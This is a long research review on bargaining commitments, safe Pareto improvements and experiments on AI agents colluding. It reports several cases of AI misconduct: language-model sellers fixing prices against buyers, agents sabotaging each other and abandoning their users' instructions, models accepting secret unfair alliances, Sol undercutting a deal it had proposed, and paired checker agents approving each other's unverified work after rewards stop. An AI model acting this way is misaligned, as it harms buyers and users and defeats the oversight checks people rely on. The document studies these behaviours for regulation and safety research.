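After T, the programs state their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each does what it said it would do, which may mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

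An agent may benefit from closing its information channels. Suppose Alice is still developing a program that will insist on an equal split. If Bob knows that she can't see his commitments, he can't influence her by committing early to a demand for 7 units. This extends the point that the target of a threat can refuse to verify it. But Bob can close his channels too, and the two may then commit to incompatible demands.

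DiGiovanni models two agents and assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. The model leaves out reputation, because there are only two agents, and the strategic choices of their developers. But it does not require the agents to commit at the same time, have fixed abilities or maximize expected utility.

It also doesn't assume that they play a Nash equilibrium, because they may be wrong about each other when they commit. In the 10-unit game, suppose each believes there is only a 20% chance that the other will commit to 7. Each then expects to get an average of 5.6 by committing and 4.6 by waiting, so both commit and get nothing. This isn't an equilibrium, because either could have got 3 by waiting, but neither can back out once they discover their mistake.

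The folk theorems for commitment devices show which outcomes are stable once agents expect them. DiGiovanni's model shows why agents may not reach any of those outcomes, although it doesn't predict how often they will fail.

### Sharing secrets only with a bound rival

Private information can also cause conflict, and conditional disclosure is one remedy. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, two countries are close to war. Suppose they are disputing a territory worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 1. The second country has a 60% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. War is therefore worth 5 to the second country if its army is strong and 1 if it is weak.

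The first country believes there is a 20% chance that the second is strong. It can offer 5, which the second country would always accept, or 1, which only a weak country would accept. Offering 1 earns the first country 7.8 on average and offering 5 earns it 5, so it offers 1. If the second country is strong, they go to war, leaving the first with 3 and the second with 5.

The second country could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover its weak point. Suppose the first country could then attack that point and leave the second country worse off by 3. Proving its strength would get the second country an offer of only 5, which is what it expects from war, so it keeps its secret. With conditional disclosure, it reveals the secret only if the first country's program is already bound not to attack and to give it, say, 6. The countries then get 4 and 6 instead of 3 and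 5.

Conditional disclosure requires each side to verify the other's program without learning its secrets too early. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where they could inspect each other and report only what their programs allow. If a copy tried to leak anything else, the box would delete its contents. They acknowledge that AI systems in 2023 lacked the necessary transparency and commitment abilities, and that separately trained agents might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. The agents must also agree on a settlement. Conditional disclosure can't resolve the 10-unit game, because nothing in it is secret.

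### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can also agree in advance to make clashes less harmful, but this can leave them both worse off. Suppose each agent in the 10-unit game gets 1 instead of 0 when both demand 7. In the equilibrium where they randomize, each now commits 50% of the time instead of 40%. The chance of a clash rises from 16% to 25%, and each agent's average payoff falls from 4.2 to 4.

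A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem. A Pareto improvement makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, and it is safe if the agents can be sure of this without knowing how they would otherwise have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2021 for people who delegate a game to representatives, such as AI agents. The people agree to give their representatives goals that differ from their own, chosen so that every possible result is at least as good for everyone as the one it replaces.

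This is credible only if others can see clearly how the representatives decide. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes commitments that an observer can check afterwards. In its example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway, and each can send its navy or negotiate. The countries first agree on what they will do for each pair of choices. Each then writes down its choice instead of acting on it at once.

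| Choices | Payoffs if they act directly | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both negotiate | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The agreement turns every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so the countries' incentives stay the same and they should make the same choices as before. (The paper gives −5.5 for the last case, but this formula gives −4.) Whatever they choose, the agreement leaves neither country worse off and at least one better off.

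The gains come from an option that neither country would choose alone. If one country controls the whole seaway, including the part that belongs to the other, it gets 8 and the other gets −1. Their total of 7 is higher than in any result of the original dispute. For example, when only the first country chooses its navy, a lottery gives the whole seaway to the first country with probability two thirds and to the second otherwise, so their average payoffs are 5 and 2. When both choose their navies, they fight only half the time and otherwise share control of the disputed part.

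A simple compromise might fail here. If each country expects to get its way and earn 5, satisfying both would take a total of 10, but no outcome gives them more than 7 combined. The safe improvement doesn't require the countries to agree on who would have won.

It relies on two assumptions: the countries never choose an action that is worse for them whatever the other does, and they play games with the same incentives in the same way. They also have to carry out the lottery's result, even when it means going to war.

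*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses a broader definition that covers any change to the agents' programs that is sure to leave each agent at least as well off. In its method, called renegotiation, the programs work out what they would have done by default and, if the result would be wasteful, replace it with one that is better for both agents. An agent could therefore add a renegotiation clause to a firm demand without giving up the demand. But agents are only sure to do at least as well as they would have with their original programs. If they demand more in those programs because they expect to renegotiate, they may lose what they would have gained, as in the version of the 10-unit game where a clash yields 1.

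### Finding an improvement and agreeing on it

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study disarmament, in which agents verifiably give up certain actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents gain if they both give up defection. But in the 10-unit game, an agent that expected to get 7 would refuse to give up the demand for 7, even if the other agent were asked to do the same.

Safe disarmament can be very hard to find in larger games. If two agents have 20 actions each, there are about a trillion combinations of actions they could keep. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether any safe disarmament exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem is NP-complete even if only one agent may give up actions. Checking whether a single proposed disarmament is safe is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their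 points, which also has no known method that is always efficient. These results concern the worst case, so many real games may be easier.

Agreements like the one in the seaway example are much easier to find. If the agents can use lotteries, a computer can efficiently decide whether such an agreement exists and look for the best one. But some games have no such agreement. A two-agent game has none if at least two possible results have different payoffs and neither can be improved for one agent without hurting the other. The 10-unit game therefore has none, because every result except a clash already uses all 10 units.

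*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how an outside investor could help even in a game like this. The agents agree to write down their demands and share the 10 units peacefully whatever they write. If both write 7, they give all 10 units to the investor and are left with nothing, as in the original game. Otherwise, they divide the units as they would have in that game. If the investor expects a clash 16% of the time, it would pay up to 1.6 units in advance for this deal. If it pays the full 1.6, the agents keep 0.8 each whatever happens, which raises their average payoff from 4.2 to 5.

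This works only if the agents do not commit to their demands before the sale, the investor does not influence them, and the price does not change what they expect of each other. The agents can keep the price hidden until they have made their demands. They also need a way to make sure they hand over the 10 units after a clash, when both would rather keep them.

The researchers also tested several kinds of safe improvement on random two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Combining agreements like the one in the seaway example with payments between the players made improvements much more common and much larger. However, disputes between real agents may not resemble games with random payoffs.

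Because payments could shift gains from one player to the other, they also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. If the players can't agree, they play the original game. An agent may therefore commit to the improvement that favours it, just as it might commit to taking 7 of the 10 units.

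## Do AI agents collude without binding agreements?

Commitment devices protect a cartel from cheating. They add little harm if AI agents would keep prices high without them, but they may make collusion last if it would otherwise break down easily. AI agents have colluded without binding agreements in many experiments, though it is less clear how stable their collusion is.

### Programs that learn to price

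In *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two learning programs set prices against each other over many rounds. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much each price will earn in the long run and updates those estimates after every round. Nobody told the programs to coordinate, and they couldn't communicate, but their prices still settled above the competitive level. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, they had learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Nobody had designed this punishment, which patient human sellers can also use to sustain a cartel.

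Economists disagree about how much this shows. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who found that programs can end up with high prices simply because they stop experimenting too early. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that prices may become competitive if a program also learns from what the prices it didn't choose would have earned.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that had a single local competitor. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

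### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 sellers in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. They instructed each seller to maximize its long-run profit and gave it a record of recent rounds and the short notes it had written to itself. The sellers reached prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds and often mentioned the danger of a price war in their notes.

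The size of the effect depended on the wording of the instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that a prompt stressing long-run profit led to profits near the monopoly level. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt pointed out that cutting prices can increase sales. Sellers given the first prompt already understood that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt seems to have changed their approach to the problem rather than given them new information.

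Models also differ widely. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares nine model families in two-seller markets, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median above 1 under both prompts tested, while GPT-5 had a median of about 0.54 under one of them. The open-source models mostly priced near or below the competitive level. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, sold below cost in most rounds when its prompt encouraged competition.

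### Markets with four different models

In most of these experiments, every seller runs on the same model, but real competitors may buy their pricing tools from different companies. Lee tested markets of four sellers using four cheap models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano). In some markets all four sellers used the same model, in others two models ran two sellers each, and in one combination every seller used a different model. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The sellers couldn't send messages, but they saw everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds.

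The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows results from the last 50 rounds for eight of the combinations. The third column gives the sellers' extra profit as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit | Markets that settled on stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
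| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

High prices did not always mean successful collusion. The GPT sellers usually drifted above the monopoly price and lost so many customers that they earned less, on average, than they would have by competing. Buyers were worse off than under a cartel, but because the sellers didn't gain, this was not collusion by the payoff definition. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

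Mixing models didn't reliably protect buyers. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both mostly stopped adjusting their prices after about 30 rounds, so markets with Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher price. Across all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than unmixed ones. Markets with one seller of each model were significantly less collusive, but the effects of particular pairings are uncertain because Lee made many comparisons.

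The sellers also did little to enforce their high prices. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. Early on, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of all new undercuts by lowering their own price in the next round. After round 30, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this. In markets with two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers, DeepSeek charged an average of 1.79 and Gemini 1.85, and each DeepSeek seller earned more than each Gemini seller.

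Many of these markets might not count as cartels under the definition in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, because a seller that cut its price often faced no immediate punishment. Prices seem to have stayed high partly because few sellers tested whether they could profit from a larger cut, which a more capable seller might well do.

### Agents that can talk to each other

Communication makes it easier to agree on a price. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still colluded by matching each other's public prices to the penny. Anthropic gives no figures for prices or profits,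 so it is unclear how much the private channel affected either.

Anthropic attributes this partly to the agents' similar behavior. That similarity also made their cooperation fragile. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents kept to an agreement that nothing appears to have enforced. Three agents were each told to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and they began sabotaging each other's work. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents settled the dispute by holding a contest to see which version ran best. In one example, the two losers abandoned their users' instructions and let the winner take over. The losers' users had no say in this, although the likely alternative was more sabotage.

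Agreements about prices have been less reliable in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, developed it from a test for single agents. In that test, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a business for a simulated year and must order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers.

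An early cartel appeared to succeed when Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated with its rivals and the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism. In a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, all three paid $1.50 for a drink, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the others agreed and Sol immediately dropped its own price to $2.14, which cut its margin from 65 cents to 64 but made it the cheapest seller. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

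A contract with a large enough fine would have stopped Sol from undercutting the others. But these accounts mostly describe individual episodes, which are weak evidence of how often such deals form or fail. Andon Labs also compared two models in other business simulations. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

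Agents in simulated auctions have also proposed price fixing openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reproduces an exchange in which a seller suggested a minimum price of 66 for goods that cost 65 and asked the others to avoid undercutting.

### Offers of a secret advantage

An agent may also be able to join an alliance that someone else set up. Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents either the secret channel from their bluffing game or secret strategic hints, and told them plainly that this was unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to invite a partner, and the alliance took effect only if the partner also accepted.

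Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. A partner's veto could prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases, so only 3% of its alliances took effect. The players who would have lost from the alliance had no veto and depended on Claude to refuse.

When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude accepted the secret channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer but accepted the neutrally worded one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's original refusals may have had little to do with fairness, since it also refused two tools that were available to every player on equal terms.

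The agents' goals affected some models' behavior. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the secret channel every time.

### A veto that both agents stop using

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines what happens to collusion after it has formed. Its experiments build on a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) in which two agents check each other's work. In each episode, each agent decides whether a short computer program contains a bug. It then has two messages of up to 200 characters to show the other agent that its answer is right, and the other agent accepts or vetoes its work.

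The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has seen the complete log of the other's work. These logs are between 2,000 and 24,000 characters long, so they never fit in the messages, and an agent that follows the rules must always reject. But each agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the other's answer was correct, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own answer is accurate. Accepting therefore usually earns more points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

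Without rewards, no pair of agents colluded in 150 episodes for each of three models. With rewards, the agents in many pairs began accepting each other's work. Once a pair had done so twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed from it under different conditions, usually for five more episodes. The study used 15 histories per model and included 1,325 runs in total. The table shows how often both agents accepted after each change.

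| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
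| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Stopping the reward made little difference to two of the models, even when every episode began with a notice that rewards were no longer given. The third, GPT-6-Luna, colluded less after the notice, but not consistently across its histories. A 10-point penalty was also ineffective unless a message explained which rule the agent had broken, and even then it worked well only on GPT-6-Luna. The penalty only cancelled the 10 points an agent earned for accepting correct work, so a larger penalty might have had more effect.

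### Replacing a partner

To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected, so the pair no longer colluded. But its partner still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. One agent's veto is therefore enough to end mutual acceptance, but not to stop its partner from approving work without checking it.

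When the reward continued, collusion often returned. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, 15 of 30 with one experienced agent had colluded twice within five episodes, compared with 2 of 15 with two new agents. The figures for Gemini were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always resumed colluding, whether or not either agent remembered doing so before. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which an agent was replaced with one that ran on a different model.

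This differs from what Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found for Q-learning programs. Collusion between those programs is fragile when they are paired with a new rival, because each program has adapted to the one it trained with. The language models in Cahyono's study had instead learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence, and they did so with any partner.

### What the agents remembered

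After the reward stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history, but deleting only part of their memories often didn't. Without their past messages, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding, while DeepSeek pairs continued in every episode and Gemini pairs in 45% of episodes. Deleting the private reflections that agents wrote after each episode had much less effect.

Some pairs began colluding through an explicit agreement. One Gemini agent, for example, suggested that both should accept if their conclusions seemed reasonable. Other pairs began when one agent privately relaxed the rule. Both kinds of collusion continued after the reward ended. When Cahyono deleted the past messages, Gemini pairs that had made an explicit agreement still colluded in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% for those that hadn't. The agents may have repeated the agreement elsewhere in their memories,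 such as in the reasons they gave for their verdicts. However, only five Gemini pairs had made an explicit agreement.

A smaller test shows that memory of the reward mattered, at least for GPT-6-Luna. After the reward stopped, five pairs kept colluding in 72% of episodes when they remembered everything. When they could remember only the last five episodes, they colluded in 24% of the first five episodes and in none of the next five, because by then they had forgotten every episode in which accepting had earned them points.

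The agents changed their behavior when the rules changed, rather than simply repeating what they had done before. In a separate test, Cahyono took histories from before the agents had colluded, when they were mostly rejecting, and changed the rule to allow summaries. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts. When Cahyono instead let colluding agents exchange complete logs and planted errors in the work, they accepted only 2 of 135 faulty answers.

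GPT-6-Luna's misconduct also stayed within narrow limits. An auditor asked colluding agents whether they had received the complete log, when their partner would lose points if they hadn't. None of them lied in 60 answers. When their partner had admitted the work might be wrong, they accepted only 2 of 27 wrong answers.

### How far this applies to cartels

The third seller in the earlier cartel could gain 400 by cheating. In Cahyono's game, an agent gains nothing by rejecting correct work, and once the reward has stopped, no choice gains it anything. The experiment therefore shows that agents will continue a forbidden practice when they lose nothing by it, but not that they would stay in a cartel when they could profit from cheating.

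It is also unclear who the victim is. The rule is meant to benefit whoever relies on the work, but that person has no payoff in the game. By the payoff definition, the agents collude only if unchecked work harms someone. The agents' good record of catching planted errors suggests they would catch mistakes if they could see the logs, but they can't see the logs when they collude.

The results also depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes. This test used only five histories.

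Cahyono also tried the method in markets with two GPT-6-Luna sellers. Collusive prices formed in three of the five markets and lasted for all 30 later rounds when neither seller was replaced. When one seller was replaced, both prices stayed in the collusive range in only 9 of 30 rounds. But the new sellers opened above the monopoly price, so replacing a seller ended the collusion by raising prices further, and the test couldn't show whether the sellers would return to competition.

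### Why the same kind of agent defects in a single round

The evidence of collusion seems to conflict with the finding that the newer models tested by Tewolde and colleagues defected almost every time in social dilemmas played once. One explanation is that sellers in the pricing experiments meet repeatedly, don't know when the last round will be, and can see how others respond. Repetition alone also led to much more cooperation in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. The models may therefore collude when they expect to gain from it in the long run and defect when there are no later rounds.

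If so, a binding agreement would do the most harm where sellers meet only once, change partners often or can hide their cheating. It might also matter more in large markets. *On the fragility of AI agent collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that adding sellers reduced collusion among language models, though Cahyono notes that the decline was not steady. The models also failed to maintain collusion with Q-learning programs.

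But Lee's sellers often ignored an undercut, which suggests that some collusion depends less on a threat of punishment than on sellers' failure to look for a more profitable price. Such collusion would break down if one seller experimented more. Cahyono cites related work by Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), who found that a single participant can break algorithmic collusion by using a strategy that does about as well over time as the best fixed choice. A contract could prevent this breakdown by making the switch to a different price unprofitable.

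More capable agents could make unenforced collusion either stronger or weaker. They may be better at recognizing that a cartel is profitable, but also at noticing when they can profit by leaving it. In the vending simulations, Fable 5 formed many cartels, while Sol undercut one it had just proposed.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the same language models with and without binding contracts in a game where they can harm outsiders. The contract experiments by Tewolde and colleagues include no such outsiders. The pricing experiments include buyers who can be harmed, but no contracts. Zeng and Rudzicz's secret alliances have victims, but a secret channel doesn't bind the agents that use it.

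Language models often form cartels without a contract. In a chip-trading game designed by Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, two agents learned to ally against a third only once they could sign contracts. Those agents started with no knowledge of the world, whereas language models are trained on text that describes cartels.

The market with three sellers would suit such an experiment. The same models could play it with no communication, with messages only, and with messages and contracts that impose a fine for selling more than an agreed amount. The researchers would record the buyers' surplus as well as the sellers' profits. If the sellers compete without contracts and form a full cartel with them, the contracts cost the buyers 2,250. If the sellers already keep the price at 50 without contracts, the buyers' surplus is 2,450, and a full cartel reduces it by only 650. If the price is already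 at the full-cartel level of 60, contracts add no immediate harm.

Even then, contracts might make the cartel last longer. The researchers could test this by hiding one seller's output for a few rounds, replacing a seller or announcing the final round. A seller could then profit from cheating, a temptation missing from Cahyono's game. The experiment should also include one-round markets, where current models are most likely to compete if they have no contract.

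The wording of the contracts would also need to vary, because models that refuse an openly unfair advantage may accept it under a neutral description. A model that rejects a "price-fixing agreement" might still sign a "production plan" with the same limits and fines.

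## Can rules allow cooperation and prevent cartels?

A ban on "price-fixing agreements" achieves little if sellers can sign the same terms and call them a "production plan". A rule that doesn't rely on labels has to be based on who takes part in an agreement, what the agreement depends on, or whom it harms. The market with three sellers shows how well such rules would work and which useful agreements they would also block.

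### A veto for outsiders

The sellers gain 900 in total from the cartel, and the buyers lose 2,250. If an agent acting for all the buyers could veto the cartel, the sellers could offer at most 900 for its consent, so the agent would refuse.

Deciding which outsiders should have this right is harder. Suppose there is a fourth seller in the market, and every seller pays 20 per unit for delivery. The other three agree to share a depot that eliminates their own delivery costs, and all four keep competing.

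| | Without the depot | With the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 28 |
| Profit of each seller sharing the depot | 400 | 784 |
| Profit of the fourth seller | 400 | 64 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 4,232 |

The fourth seller loses 336, so the depot meets the payoff definition of collusion, even though buyers pay less. If every outsider had a veto, the fourth seller would want at least 336 to let its rivals become more efficient, and it could hold out for most of the 1,152 they gain.

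Giving only the buyers a veto avoids this problem, but their agent could also demand a share of the 1,152, even though the buyers already gain 1,032 from the lower price. If thousands of buyers each had a veto, hardly any agreement would pass. A regulator could decide on the buyers' behalf without holding out for payment, but it would have to estimate everyone's gains and losses itself.

### Limits on contract terms

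Lawmakers could instead forbid contracts that depend on prices or output, which would void a fine for selling more than 20 units. But the three sellers could divide the customers into three equal groups and fine any member that sells to another's group. Each seller would have a monopoly over a third of the market, so it would charge 60, sell 20 units and earn 1,200. This is the same result as the cartel's, although the contract has no terms on prices or output.

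A ban on dividing customers would close this gap, but it would also stop delivery agents from splitting a city into routes. A ban on terms that limit output would be a bigger problem for fishing fleets, because they can hardly protect a lake without agreeing on how much each fleet may catch.

A cap on fines doesn't separate good agreements from bad ones either. A fine has to exceed what an agent gains by cheating, which is 400 in the cartel and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. In both cases, a cap breaks the agreement only if it rules out a fine that large.

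But a cap can work against contracts that exclude a rival. In Aghion and Bolton's example, the existing seller has a cost of 50 and a price of 75, and a penalty of 50 forces any rival to charge no more than 25. If the law limited the penalty to the seller's lost profit of 25, a rival could win the sale at a price of 50, so any rival with lower costs than the seller's could enter. The same limit wouldn't stop the cartel, because a member that cheats costs the other two 400 each, so they could still fine it 800, twice its gain.

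### Limits on exit and membership

A ban on clauses that end an agreement when a member leaves wouldn't break the cartel, because the other two sellers would go back to competing anyway. To break it, the law would have to hold those two sellers to 20 units each. A seller would then earn 1,600 by leaving instead of 900, and no seller would want to be one of those still limited to 20 units. But the same rule would break up the public goods agreement, because a player would also gain by leaving it.

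Open membership does even less to stop a cartel. If a fourth seller entered the market, the cartel would admit it voluntarily, and buyers would still pay 60. If the newcomer stayed out of the cartel, the original three would do better competing than restricting output, and the price would fall to 24. Buyers would be better off if the cartel could not admit new members.

Open membership works better when members share something useful and still compete for customers. In Yi's example of four firms that lower their costs by pooling assets, admitting the excluded firm cuts the price from 3.20 to 2.00. A regulator could therefore require open membership only where members keep competing, and let them charge a joining fee to protect their investments.

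### Disclosure

If agents had to disclose their agreements, a regulator could distinguish an agreement to share a depot from an agreement to limit output. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests that platforms also require documentation of each agent's design, objectives and training data. For agents built on open models, the documentation would include the system prompt and any extra training.

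But public information can help a cartel police itself. In 2016, the European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they weren't bound to make, because rivals could use the announcements as signals. Publishing everyone's sales could help the three sellers by exposing cheating sooner, as a shared blockchain record could. Agents could avoid this by disclosing the terms of their agreements but not their sales, and by reporting to a regulator instead of one another.

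Disclosure would also miss pricing rules like those in Brown and MacKay's market, which raise prices without any agreement.

### Borrowing from the fight against human cartels

Governments have long tried to stop people from forming cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* sorts their methods into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents.

| Method | Example among people | Version for AI agents | Main difficulties |
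|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion | Cut an agent's reward, remove its tools or exclude it | A developer can alter or copy an agent to escape its record |
| Leniency | MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the truck cartel | Grant immunity to the first agent that reports | Agents may file false reports, or collude without any awareness of it |
| Monitoring | Regulators screen bids for suspicious patterns | Log messages and actions, and use other agents to check them | Agents may hide messages, or behave alike without coordinating |
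| Market design | Sealed bids let a member undercut its cartel unseen | Delay information, limit messages and bring in new agents | The same limits hinder useful cooperation |
| Governance | Bidders certify that they acted independently | Require outside audits, staged deployment and a way to shut agents down | People can't review millions of interactions a day |

The paper is mostly conceptual and doesn't test these proposals itself. It warns that the methods can undermine each other. For example, limits on communication may prevent an agent from reporting a cartel.

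One form of leniency, which the paper credits to Banerjee (2023), guarantees the income of the first seller to abandon a cartel if the other members punish that seller. For example, a regulator could promise the seller 1,200 in every later round. The seller would earn 1,600 in the round when it cheated and at least as much as a loyal member afterward. Every member would want to cheat first, so the cartel would collapse. Banerjee expects that the regulator would never have to pay.

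This guarantee works against a cartel that relies on later punishment, but a contract with a fine of 500 would defeat it. Cheating would then earn 1,100 in the first round and 1,200 afterwards, less than staying loyal, so the regulator would also have to void the fine. Offering the same guarantee to fishing fleets would destroy their quota just as easily, so the regulator still has to know which agreements are harmful. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* calls this the boundary problem and offers no general solution.

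### Published rules and enforced penalties

Several experiments in 2026 tested language-model sellers under rules. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used markets with two sellers and two products. The sellers ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with some pairs using the same model and others using different ones. They measured collusion by how far each seller specialized in one product and dominated that product's market, compared with the competitive outcome.

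Some sellers' prompts banned collusion. Others faced published rules that a separate program enforced. The program monitored the market for suspicious patterns. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and suspended the seller as a last resort. Sellers could earn relief by returning to competitive behavior. The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times.

| Arrangement | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average total profit |
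|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% | 24.4% | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini sellers colluded more with it than without it. The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. But they relied on frequent intervention, with 427 fines and at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. The fines also account for some of the fall in profit.

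The rules may not transfer well to other cartels. They mainly penalized specialization and market dominance, which the researchers also used to measure whether the rules worked. The three sellers' cartel would pass both tests, because each member has exactly a third of the market, as it does under competition. The rules could also punish useful specialization when each firm is better at making a different product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that sellers might learn to game fixed thresholds.

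They also state that deterrence requires the chance of detection times the penalty to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. Each of the three sellers gains 300 a round from the cartel. If a regulator has a 10% chance of catching them in any round, the penalty must be at least 3,000, or two and a half times a member's profit in that round.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compares other kinds of rule in a market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. In one version, the prompt included a warning that someone was monitoring the market. In another, a hidden formula reduced the sellers' profits when they kept prices above the competitive level, by an amount that grew with the accumulated overcharge. A third added a seller that set random prices near the competitive level. On the scale below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

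| Rule | Position on the scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Added seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

Adding a seller worked best, but a regulator can't easily create a new competitor, and prices below the competitive level may not be sustainable. These results are for a prompt with an instruction not to undermine profitability. A different prompt, with a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales volume, brought the average to −0.17 without any rule. The wording of the prompt therefore mattered about as much as the penalties, although seven runs per version is too few to be confident about the size of either effect.

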